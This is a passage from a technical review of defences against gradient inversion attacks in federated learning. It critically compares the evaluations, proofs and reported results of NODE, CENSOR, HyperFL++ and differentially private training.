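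SVDefense also had an advantage in tuning. Luo and colleagues tried nine values of its strength setting on CIFAR-10, found that accuracy levelled off once the setting reached about 0.3, and used that value in the comparison. They used a single noise scale, 0.03, for the noise defences on three of the four tasks.

HyperFL++, the defence in which clients share only a network that generates part of the model, has a similar baseline problem. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy for HyperFL++ and 70.0% for ordinary federated averaging. But HyperFL++ gives each client a personal model, which helps when clients have different data. A personalised method that didn't stop the attack reached 72.5%. With 100 clients, HyperFL++ reached 74.8%, federated averaging 76.2% and the best personalised method 80.1%. Compared with these personalised methods, HyperFL++'s privacy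 protection therefore seems to reduce accuracy by about one point with 20 clients and about five with 100.

### Noise at right angles to the gradient

Ren and Zhang proposed NODE in November 2026 to get strong protection without the usual loss of accuracy. With $n$ a random vector at right angles to the true gradient $g$, the client sends

$$g' = g + \|g\|_2 \tan\theta\; \frac{n}{\|n\|_2}$$

The fixed cosine similarity is $\alpha = \cos\theta$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. The similarity must stay above zero, because an exactly perpendicular step can't lower a convex loss.

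They set two conditions for a good defence. The convergence condition limits how much higher the final loss may be than without the defence. Suppose that the loss is strongly convex with curvature of at least $c$, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $l$, and that the defence leaves the gradient correct on average. With a fixed, small enough learning rate $\eta$, the expected excess loss then settles at or below

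$$\frac{\eta\, l\, M}{2c}$$

where $M$ is the part of the noise variance that remains as the gradient shrinks to zero. For ordinary Gaussian noise $M$ is positive, so this bound never reaches zero. NODE's noise shrinks with the gradient, so $M$ is zero and the excess loss disappears.

Under the theorem, NODE's noise still slows training, because the learning rate can be at most $\alpha^2/l$, compared with $1/l$ for undefended training. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this limit is 100 times smaller, and the guaranteed speed of convergence falls by the same factor. The proof also assumes that the client uses the gradient over all the data. With small batches, individual gradients usually don't vanish at the best model, so NODE's noise doesn't either. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. For other losses, the paper bounds only the average size of the gradient.

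The safety condition requires every image that exactly matches the sent gradient to be far from the private image $x$. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $l_g$ as the image changes, any such image $x'$ satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \ge \frac{\|g' - g\|_2}{l_g}$$

This is true, but it is weak evidence of protection. A client that multiplied its gradient by ten would also make $\|g'-g\|_2$ large, but the cosine attack would work as well as before.

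Ren and Zhang also say that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, at a matching noise scale. This is wrong under the usual definition. Since $\|g'\|_2 = \|g\|_2/\alpha$, anyone who knows $\alpha$ can calculate the exact length of the true gradient. If changing one example changes that length, the two datasets can never produce the same output, so no finite $\varepsilon$ can hold with a useful $\delta$. The proof compares only the amount of noise and doesn't account for what the length of $g'$ reveals.

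The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Ren and Zhang ran five attacks on CIFAR-10 and reported SSIM, where lower means better protection. The last two columns below are calculated from their results:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Mean of five attacks | Mean without CI-Net | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.546 | 0.436 | 0.987 |
| Pruning, 90% | 89.66% | 0.220 | 0.062 | 0.851 |
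| Dual pruning | 89.50% | 0.205 | 0.054 | 0.808 |
| Gradient dropout, 0.3 | 87.84% | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.220 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.174 | 0.144 | 0.293 |
| Outpost | 61.68% | 0.240 | 0.065 | 0.940 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 90.30% | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.242 |
| NODE, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 89.31% | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.156 |

NODE's lead in the mean comes from one attack, CI-Net. Without CI-Net, dual pruning is slightly ahead. But a real attacker would choose the strongest attack, and by that measure NODE at 0.1 is clearly best. Under CI-Net, pruning scores 0.851 (standard deviation 0.081) and NODE at 0.2 scores 0.242 (standard deviation 0.077). Under DGGI, an attack based on a diffusion model, both kinds of pruning and both NODE settings score about the same, between 0.15 and 0.17, with standard deviations of about 0.11.

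Only NODE has a proper curve of accuracy against leakage. As $\alpha$ fell from 0.7 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, accuracy fell from 91.23% to 90.74%, 90.30% and 89.31%, while the SSIM of CI-Net's reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.561, 0.242 and 0.079. Stronger pruning might be competitive, since 99% pruning has an FSIM (another similarity score) of 0.660 under CI-Net, close to the 0.652 for NODE at $\alpha = 0.2$. However, the main CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out 99% pruning, so readers can't see its accuracy.

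The FSIM results also conflict with the table above. Under CI-Net, Outpost's reconstructions are nearly perfect by SSIM (0.940) but poor by FSIM (0.635), while Soteria's are poor by SSIM (0.412) and nearly perfect by FSIM (0.986). The two measures are unlikely to disagree this much in both directions, so the results probably come from different runs or contain swapped entries.

Outpost's accuracy is 30 points below the undefended model's here, but Luo and colleagues found the two close, also with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At least one of the two comparisons probably used a poor setting or implementation.

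### Where differentially private training fits

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$, sums the clipped gradients over a batch of $B$ examples, and adds noise of scale $\sigma C$ to the sum. The noise in the average gradient has scale $\sigma C/B$, so increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 makes it 32 times smaller. Using more examples per step weakens the privacy guarantee, but large batches often still improve accuracy. Starting from a model pretrained on public data also helps.

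Huang and colleagues left DP-SGD out because most versions for photographs rely on pretraining, while models can be trained from scratch with pruning or InstaHide, so the accuracy figures wouldn't be comparable. DP-SGD is also difficult to use in federated learning if the server is the attacker and sees each update. Every client then has to add enough noise to protect itself, and a client with 500 images can't form a batch of 4,096.

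DP-SGD also comes with a guarantee, $\varepsilon$, which a table of PSNR scores doesn't show. Many papers add a fixed amount of noise to the gradient and label the result "DP" in their tables. Luo and colleagues, and Ren and Zhang, both label such rows with the noise scale but give no $\varepsilon$, so the rows test noise as an ordinary defence rather than one with a stated guarantee.

### The case for a stronger baseline

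Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that DP-SGD shouldn't be held to a higher standard than a defence without a privacy guarantee. If the new defence is tuned for accuracy, DP-SGD should be too, even if DP-SGD's $\varepsilon$ becomes meaningless. They tested five defences by running membership inference attacks on trained models. None of the papers that proposed these defences had compared them with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

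Aerni and colleagues used recent training techniques to tune DP-SGD to at least 88% accuracy. Its $\varepsilon$ was over 3,000, but the best of the five defences they compared it with leaked ten times as much at slightly lower accuracy. When they pushed DP-SGD to 91%, its $\varepsilon$ was above $10^8$, and the defences with similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Two of the five were slightly more accurate, at 92% to 93%, but DP-SGD also stopped protecting well at about 92%.

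They also object to average scores. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the attack identified 4% of the training images while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the others. Over many training runs, it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most vulnerable image. Their extreme example is a "defence" that reveals only whether one particular person is in the dataset. With 50,000 examples, this raises the average success rate by at most 0.002 percentage points.

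Measuring the most vulnerable image directly took 20,000 trained models. Aerni and colleagues got close to the same result with 64 models by inserting 500 deliberately mislabelled images, called canaries, and scoring only those. Some defences needed different canaries, such as unusual pictures or near-duplicates. Scoring on canaries changed the ranking of the defences. One that trains its final model only on synthetic images looked among the most private on average but was second worst on canaries.

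*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts these arguments and concludes that differential privacy, tuned for a practical balance between privacy and accuracy, is a reasonable defence. The ranking may not hold for gradient inversion. Aerni and colleagues' attacker sees only the finished model, and noise that hides an example in that model may be too weak to hide it in a single update. They also used only one dataset.

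Their criticism of weak baselines does apply here. Guo and colleagues compared HyperFL++ with three differentially private methods, all at $\varepsilon = 4$. These methods reached 29%, 51% and 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, compared with 70% without a defence. They were at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues had to adapt them to a server that sees each client's update. But HyperFL++ offers no differential privacy guarantee, so the comparison also needs versions of these methods with less noise, tuned to about 70% accuracy and attacked in the same way.

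### Computation, communication and active rounds

Defences can slow training as well as reduce accuracy. In Ren and Zhang's tests, one pass over CIFAR-10 took 84 seconds without a defence, 103 with NODE and 9,349 with Soteria. Luo and colleagues left Soteria out of their accuracy comparison because it was too slow to run in every round. The slowdown also depends on the hardware. Adding noise made training two to three times slower on two small Nvidia boards, but made little difference on a Raspberry Pi because training there was already so slow.

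SVDefense reduced total communication time by 24% to 49% because the client sends smaller matrices. Luo and colleagues count no saving for the other defences, but whether there is one depends on how the client sends the gradient. After 90% pruning, a client could send only the remaining entries and their positions, which would cut the upload to about a fifth of its size if each value and each position takes 32 bits.

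Computation per round can also be misleading. On CIFAR-10, HyperFL++ needed about twice as much computation per round as federated averaging, but about 30% less in total, because it reached the target accuracy in 42 rounds instead of 123. Some of this reduction in rounds comes from personalisation, since the two personalised methods without effective protection needed only 60 and 76 rounds.

Some defences are active for only part of training. Baglin and colleagues summarise the results of their repeated attacks in a Recovery Consistency Index, roughly the average LPIPS over the whole run. But an average can hide a short unprotected period. If LPIPS is 0.7 in 95 rounds and 0.1 in the other five, the average is still 0.67. Clients usually train on the same images repeatedly, so those five rounds may be enough to expose them. Evaluators should also report the lowest LPIPS in any round.

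Accuracy and leakage also have to be measured with the defence active for the same part of training. CENSOR's recommended setting protects only the first few passes over the data, and Luo and colleagues found that its accuracy was close to that of undefended training. When they kept CENSOR on throughout training, accuracy fell by 14 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on handwritten characters, 9 on spoken keywords and 18 on recognising physical activities from motion sensors.

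## What does one published comparison show when it is read closely?

*CENSOR*, which proposes a defence of the same name, compares defences more carefully than most papers do. CENSOR keeps the model accurate mainly because clients apply the defence only during the first few passes over the data. Two later papers have questioned the defence, one by retesting it and the other by reporting an error in its implementation.

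### How the defence works

CENSOR is a version of orthogonal projection. The client removes the part of a random vector that points along the true gradient $g$ and rescales the rest to get a candidate update $u$. It tries 20 candidates on its own examples and sends the one that gives the lowest loss.

The paper's full title calls this "Bayesian sampling" because choosing a candidate can be seen as drawing from a probability distribution. If candidate $i$ has loss $L_i$, its probability is proportional to $e^{-L_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. With two candidates whose losses are 2.2 and 2.3, the one with the lower loss is chosen 52% of the time at $T = 1$ and over 99.9% of the time at $T = 0.01$. As $T$ approaches zero, the method becomes simply taking the candidate with the lowest loss.

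A ResNet-18's gradient has 11 million dimensions, so a random vector is already almost at right angles to it, with a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.0003. Removing the part along the gradient $g$ therefore changes the random vector very little. With CENSOR, the client sends essentially noise alone, rather than the gradient plus noise that it would send with ordinary Gaussian noise.

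If the defence works as described, the server gets very little information about the private image. It gets one equation, which says that the image's gradient is perpendicular to $u$, and the fact that $u$ did better than 19 other candidates. This is good reason to expect strong protection, but it leaves open how the server can train a model on such updates.

### What the comparison controls

*CENSOR* tests its defence against five attacks: Inverting Gradients, GradInversion, GIAS, GGL and GIFD. The last three use an image generator to search for the private image. The paper compares its defence with four others: Gaussian noise, clipping, sparsification (which, like pruning, drops small gradient entries) and Soteria. The images come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs.

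All the attacks minimise the cosine distance and are run against an untrained ResNet-18, one image at a time. The scores on four metrics are averages over ten images, using the best of four runs for each attack.

Much of this is good practice. An untrained model and a batch of one usually help the attacker, so a failed attack here is stronger evidence for the defence than a failure in a setting that is harder for the attacker. Testing different kinds of attack is also useful, because some defences stop a search over pixels but not a search with a generator. Readers can also see where the four reported metrics conflict.

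The code released with *CENSOR* contains all five attacks and all four rival defences in one repository, so other researchers can rerun the comparison on the same images and models. It also uses a face generator trained on FFHQ, so the private portraits resemble the generator's training pictures and may be among them. This helps the attacker too, which is reasonable when testing a defence.

CENSOR reports using official implementations of the attacks, but this is doubtful for GradInversion, which other researchers have had to rebuild. Part of the code in CENSOR's repository is adapted from other projects, so its GradInversion is probably also a rebuilt version. GradInversion was designed to use Euclidean distance, so switching it to cosine distance changes the attack further.

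Using the cosine distance throughout also affects the results for the competing defences. For example, clipping the whole gradient at once changes only its length, which the cosine distance ignores, so it has no effect on any of the five attacks. A poor score for clipping could therefore be predicted from the choice of distance, without an experiment.

Two of the competing defences come from papers with other aims. The repository credits sparsification to a paper on reducing communication, and noise to one on hiding whether a client took part in training. Both are reasonable baselines, but the comparison omits newer defences designed against gradient inversion, such as PRECODE, Outpost and dual pruning.

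### An undefended client that looks safer

On CIFAR-10, GradInversion reaches 17.2 decibels without a defence, 22.2 against noise and 23.8 against sparsification. If these figures are taken literally, sparsification makes the leak much worse, since a gain of 6.6 decibels over no defence means that the pixel error is more than four times smaller.

But an attacker can sparsify a full gradient before starting the search, so the undefended score of 17.2 decibels is too low and should be at least 23.8.

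Chance could explain part of the gap, because the comparison used only ten images, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If the difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of 5 decibels across images, the average over ten images would have a standard error of 1.6 decibels, and a gap of 6.6 decibels would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Unless the images vary much more than that, the more likely explanation is that GradInversion was badly tuned for clean gradients. It is also the attack least likely to have official code.

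These scores are therefore weak evidence about noise and sparsification, and they don't show that either is harmful. They also make CENSOR's own GradInversion score hard to judge, because an attack that does this badly on a clean gradient may do badly on a defended one for the same reason. The better evidence for CENSOR comes from attacks that work well on undefended clients.

### Metrics that disagree about GGL

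Under the GGL attack on ImageNet, CENSOR leaks slightly more than no defence when measured by PSNR, but far less when measured by LPIPS and SSIM.

PSNR is probably the misleading metric here. GGL tends to produce a sharp picture whose details don't line up with the original, even without a defence. PSNR penalises such pictures heavily. Suppose the pixel values in both the original and the reconstruction have a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the same mean. If the two pictures are unrelated pixel by pixel, the expected squared error is

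$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

A plain image of the average colour has an error of $\sigma^2$, so its PSNR is 3 decibels higher than that of the sharp but misaligned picture. A bland reconstruction under CENSOR could therefore have a higher PSNR than a recognisable one from an undefended client.

The LPIPS and SSIM scores are good evidence that CENSOR changes GGL's output, but weaker evidence of how much private detail the defence hides, because GGL can generate a plausible image of the right class from the label alone. If GGL has to infer the label from the update, CENSOR may just cause it to generate an image of the wrong class. That would worsen both scores even if the undefended attack had recovered nothing beyond the class.

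Running GGL with the correct label and a random vector would separate these effects. If the resulting pictures scored about as well as those from an undefended client, GGL would be getting little from the gradient except the label.

### Batches of four

*CENSOR* also tests batches of four images, excluding batches in which two images share a label. With these batches, the four rival defences score almost the same as no defence.

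There are two possible explanations. Either the rival defences, at the strengths tested, add almost no protection in batches of four, or the attacks recover so little from any batch of four that a moderate benefit can't show. Either way, the results don't support a ranking of the rival defences. They also don't show that these defences would fail at higher strengths, since enough noise or sparsification will stop any attack.

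Excluding batches with repeated labels makes the test easier for the attacker, but how much easier depends on the dataset. If CIFAR-10 images are drawn at random, the rule removes about half of all batches of four. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it removes fewer than one in a hundred. If a client's data comes mostly from one or two classes, the rule would exclude nearly every batch, so the results may not apply to that client.

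### What averaging can test

The paper also includes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about CENSOR's random draws and averages over them. Luo and colleagues cite the attack as an example of expectation over transformation, the technique that defeated several randomised defences against adversarial examples.

An attacker is unlikely to learn much by applying CENSOR to the gradient of a guessed image many times and averaging the results. Each random vector $r$ is as likely as its opposite $-r$, and the two produce opposite candidates, $u$ and $-u$. Choosing by loss hardly changes this for small steps, because $u$ and $-u$ then change the loss by almost the same amount. The average therefore shrinks towards zero whether or not the guess is right, which leaves the attacker nothing to match.

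CENSOR would pass this test whether or not its updates leaked through some other route. A more suitable attack would use what the attacker actually knows. If $u$ is exactly perpendicular to the private image's gradient, then

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(x^*, y^*),\, u \big\rangle = 0$$

The usual cosine attack searches for an image whose gradient points the same way as $u$, which is the opposite of what this equation requires. The private image's gradient has a cosine similarity of exactly zero with $u$, so the attack ranks wrong images above it. The main results therefore come from an attack with the wrong objective, much like the standard attack on a pruned gradient.

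Correcting the objective probably wouldn't help much with a single update. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and one equation can't determine them. Even if the client separately made each layer's update perpendicular, a ResNet-18 would give only 62 equations, one for each block of parameters. Five such updates from the same image would give 310.

An attacker with an image generator needs far fewer equations, because the attacker searches only for a latent code of perhaps a few hundred numbers. It is not known whether this attack would work. Random guesses also come close to satisfying each equation, so the attacker would have to measure very small differences in cosine similarity. Still, the attack would test CENSOR's central idea more directly than averaging does.

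### Waiting until the defence is off

Luo and colleagues found an easier way around CENSOR by waiting until it was switched off. Following the original paper, they used the defence only for the first five epochs (passes over the data). On MNIST digits, the standard Inverting Gradients attack reached 8.2 decibels while CENSOR was active. In the later epochs, the best result was 16.4 decibels, and LPIPS fell from 0.696 to 0.288.

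A completely black image would score about 9.5 decibels on typical MNIST digits, so the attack recovered essentially nothing from the defended updates. The 16.4 decibels from later epochs is well above that level, so those reconstructions must contain real information about the digits.

However, the two scores measure different things. The first is for a defended gradient from a model early in training. The second is the best result over several epochs for an ordinary gradient from a later model, so it shows how much an undefended client leaks at that stage, but not whether a perpendicular update can be inverted.

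The later score also gives some support to the idea behind CENSOR's schedule, that early rounds need the most protection. Against 90% pruning, Luo and colleagues' adaptive attack on MNIST reached 36.1 decibels. If that attack targeted an untrained model, as their main tests did, then a few epochs of training protected the digits better than pruning 90% of the gradient. Du and colleagues also found that leakage is greatest in early rounds.

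But some leakage remains, and clients usually train on the same images in every epoch, so an image that CENSOR protects in epoch 1 is exposed in epoch 6. A client could avoid this by using each image only while the defence is on, but the model would then learn very little from them.

The attacker doesn't need to know in advance when the defence stops. It can store every update and attack them all, or compare each client's updates from one round to the next. True gradients from the same data often point in similar directions in neighbouring rounds, while CENSOR's updates should be almost unrelated. A sudden rise in similarity would show that the client had switched off the defence.

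The retest therefore shows that an attack can get around the schedule, but leaves open whether the perpendicular updates themselves are safe. This distinction matters to a client only if it can leave the defence on and still get acceptable accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that leaving it on lowered accuracy by 8 to 18 points, depending on the task. CENSOR's low leakage comes from rounds when it is on, while its high accuracy comes from a training run in which it is mostly off. No single setting in their tests gave both low leakage and high accuracy throughout training.

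### A row that mixes two models

Luo and colleagues' main tables also include CENSOR, next to clients with no defence:

| Test | PSNR, no defence | PSNR, CENSOR | LPIPS, no defence | LPIPS, CENSOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| EMNIST, ResNet-18 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, LeNet | 17.2 | 16.3 | 0.431 | 0.516 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 11.5 | 11.2 | 0.353 | 0.379 |

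The 4.6-decibel drop in PSNR with CENSOR on CIFAR-10 probably shouldn't be read as moderate protection. Luo and colleagues say that they attacked the first round of training, but also that they used the same adaptive attack on CENSOR as on MNIST, which targets only the rounds after the defence stops, and these can't both be true of CENSOR. The SSIM of 0.69 suggests that they attacked a later, undefended round, because updates perpendicular to the gradient shouldn't give reconstructions that good.

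If so, both columns describe clients with no active defence, and the differences between them come from how far the model had been trained. This would also explain why CENSOR seems to make PSNR worse on EMNIST. To measure how much the schedule helps, an evaluator would have to compare CENSOR with an undefended client at every round of training, and compare the worst round of each.

### Can a model learn from perpendicular steps?

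For a small step of size $\eta$ along an update $u$, the loss changes approximately as

$$L(\theta - \eta u) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g, u\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,u^\top H u$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss through the middle term. If $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, that term is zero, and only the last one is left. It is much smaller for small steps, and it lowers the loss only if the loss curves downwards along $u$.

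At the point $(1, 0)$, the loss $L = \frac12(a^2 + b^2)$ is 0.5 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$. A step of 0.1 against the gradient leads to $(0.9, 0)$ and lowers the loss to 0.405. A step of 0.1 perpendicular to the gradient leads to $(1, 0.1)$ or $(1, -0.1)$ and raises the loss to 0.505. Ren and Zhang prove that no perpendicular step can lower a convex loss, meaning one that never curves downwards.

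Neural network losses aren't convex, so some perpendicular steps do help, and CENSOR tries 20 candidates to find one. But this search is very slow. Even without the perpendicular requirement, the best of 20 random directions in 11 million dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 to the best direction. CENSOR's projection also removes whatever part of that small alignment lies along the gradient.

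The published pseudocode in *CENSOR* starts with the raw gradient as its current choice and replaces it only when a candidate lowers the loss. If none of the 20 candidates does, the client sends the raw gradient unprotected.

How often this happens depends on how likely a random candidate is to lower the loss. If the chance is 50%, all 20 candidates will fail about once in a million updates. If it is 10%, they will all fail 12% of the time, and if it is 1%, 82% of the time. For a model with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, they always fail, so a client following the pseudocode would send its true gradient every time.

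A test on ten images could easily miss this problem. If the client sends the raw gradient in 5% of updates, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten test images is affected. The client may also send it more often as training goes on, because the model approaches a minimum and the loss curves upwards in more directions. When no candidate lowers the loss, a safer version would send nothing or one of the failed candidates.

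### The reported error

In a footnote to their November 2026 paper, Ren and Zhang report an error in CENSOR's defence function. They say the error gives the updates a positive cosine similarity to the true gradient, and that training "may no longer succeed" once it is corrected.

The NODE paper doesn't say which line is wrong, how large the similarity is or which models failed to train. It also leaves CENSOR out of its comparison, so it gives no scores for the original or the corrected version. NODE, the method it proposes, is a rival to CENSOR and deliberately keeps a small positive similarity. The footnote alone is therefore limited evidence.

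But the reported error is consistent with both the mathematics and Luo and colleagues' results. When they left CENSOR on throughout training, accuracy on recognising spoken keywords fell 9 points, from 78.0% to about 69%. Guessing among the task's 35 or so words would give about 3%. A ResNet-18 seems unlikely to learn that much from updates that were truly perpendicular to the gradient. The updates may have had some similarity to the gradient, the client may often have sent the raw gradient because no candidate lowered the loss, or Luo and colleagues may have implemented CENSOR differently.

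If the reported error is real, it mostly undermines the evidence on accuracy. Assuming the leakage tests used the same faulty function, they measured updates that contained some of the true gradient, so a corrected version would probably leak less. In the NODE tests, the CI-Net attack recovered little at a cosine similarity of 0.1 but far more at 0.3. A small error could therefore barely change the leakage results while providing most of the training signal.

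Occasionally sending the raw gradient is worse than a small, steady similarity, which weakens the protection of every update only slightly, because a raw gradient completely exposes the images in that update. The average cosine similarity over many rounds could be the same in both cases, so an evaluator should record the similarity of each update separately and count how often the client sends the raw gradient.

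CENSOR's code is public, so others can check this without running any attacks. They would only need to compute the cosine similarity between each update and the true gradient, then fix any error and retrain the model. CENSOR's developers had published no reply by early December 2026, but Ren and Zhang's paper was then less than two weeks old.
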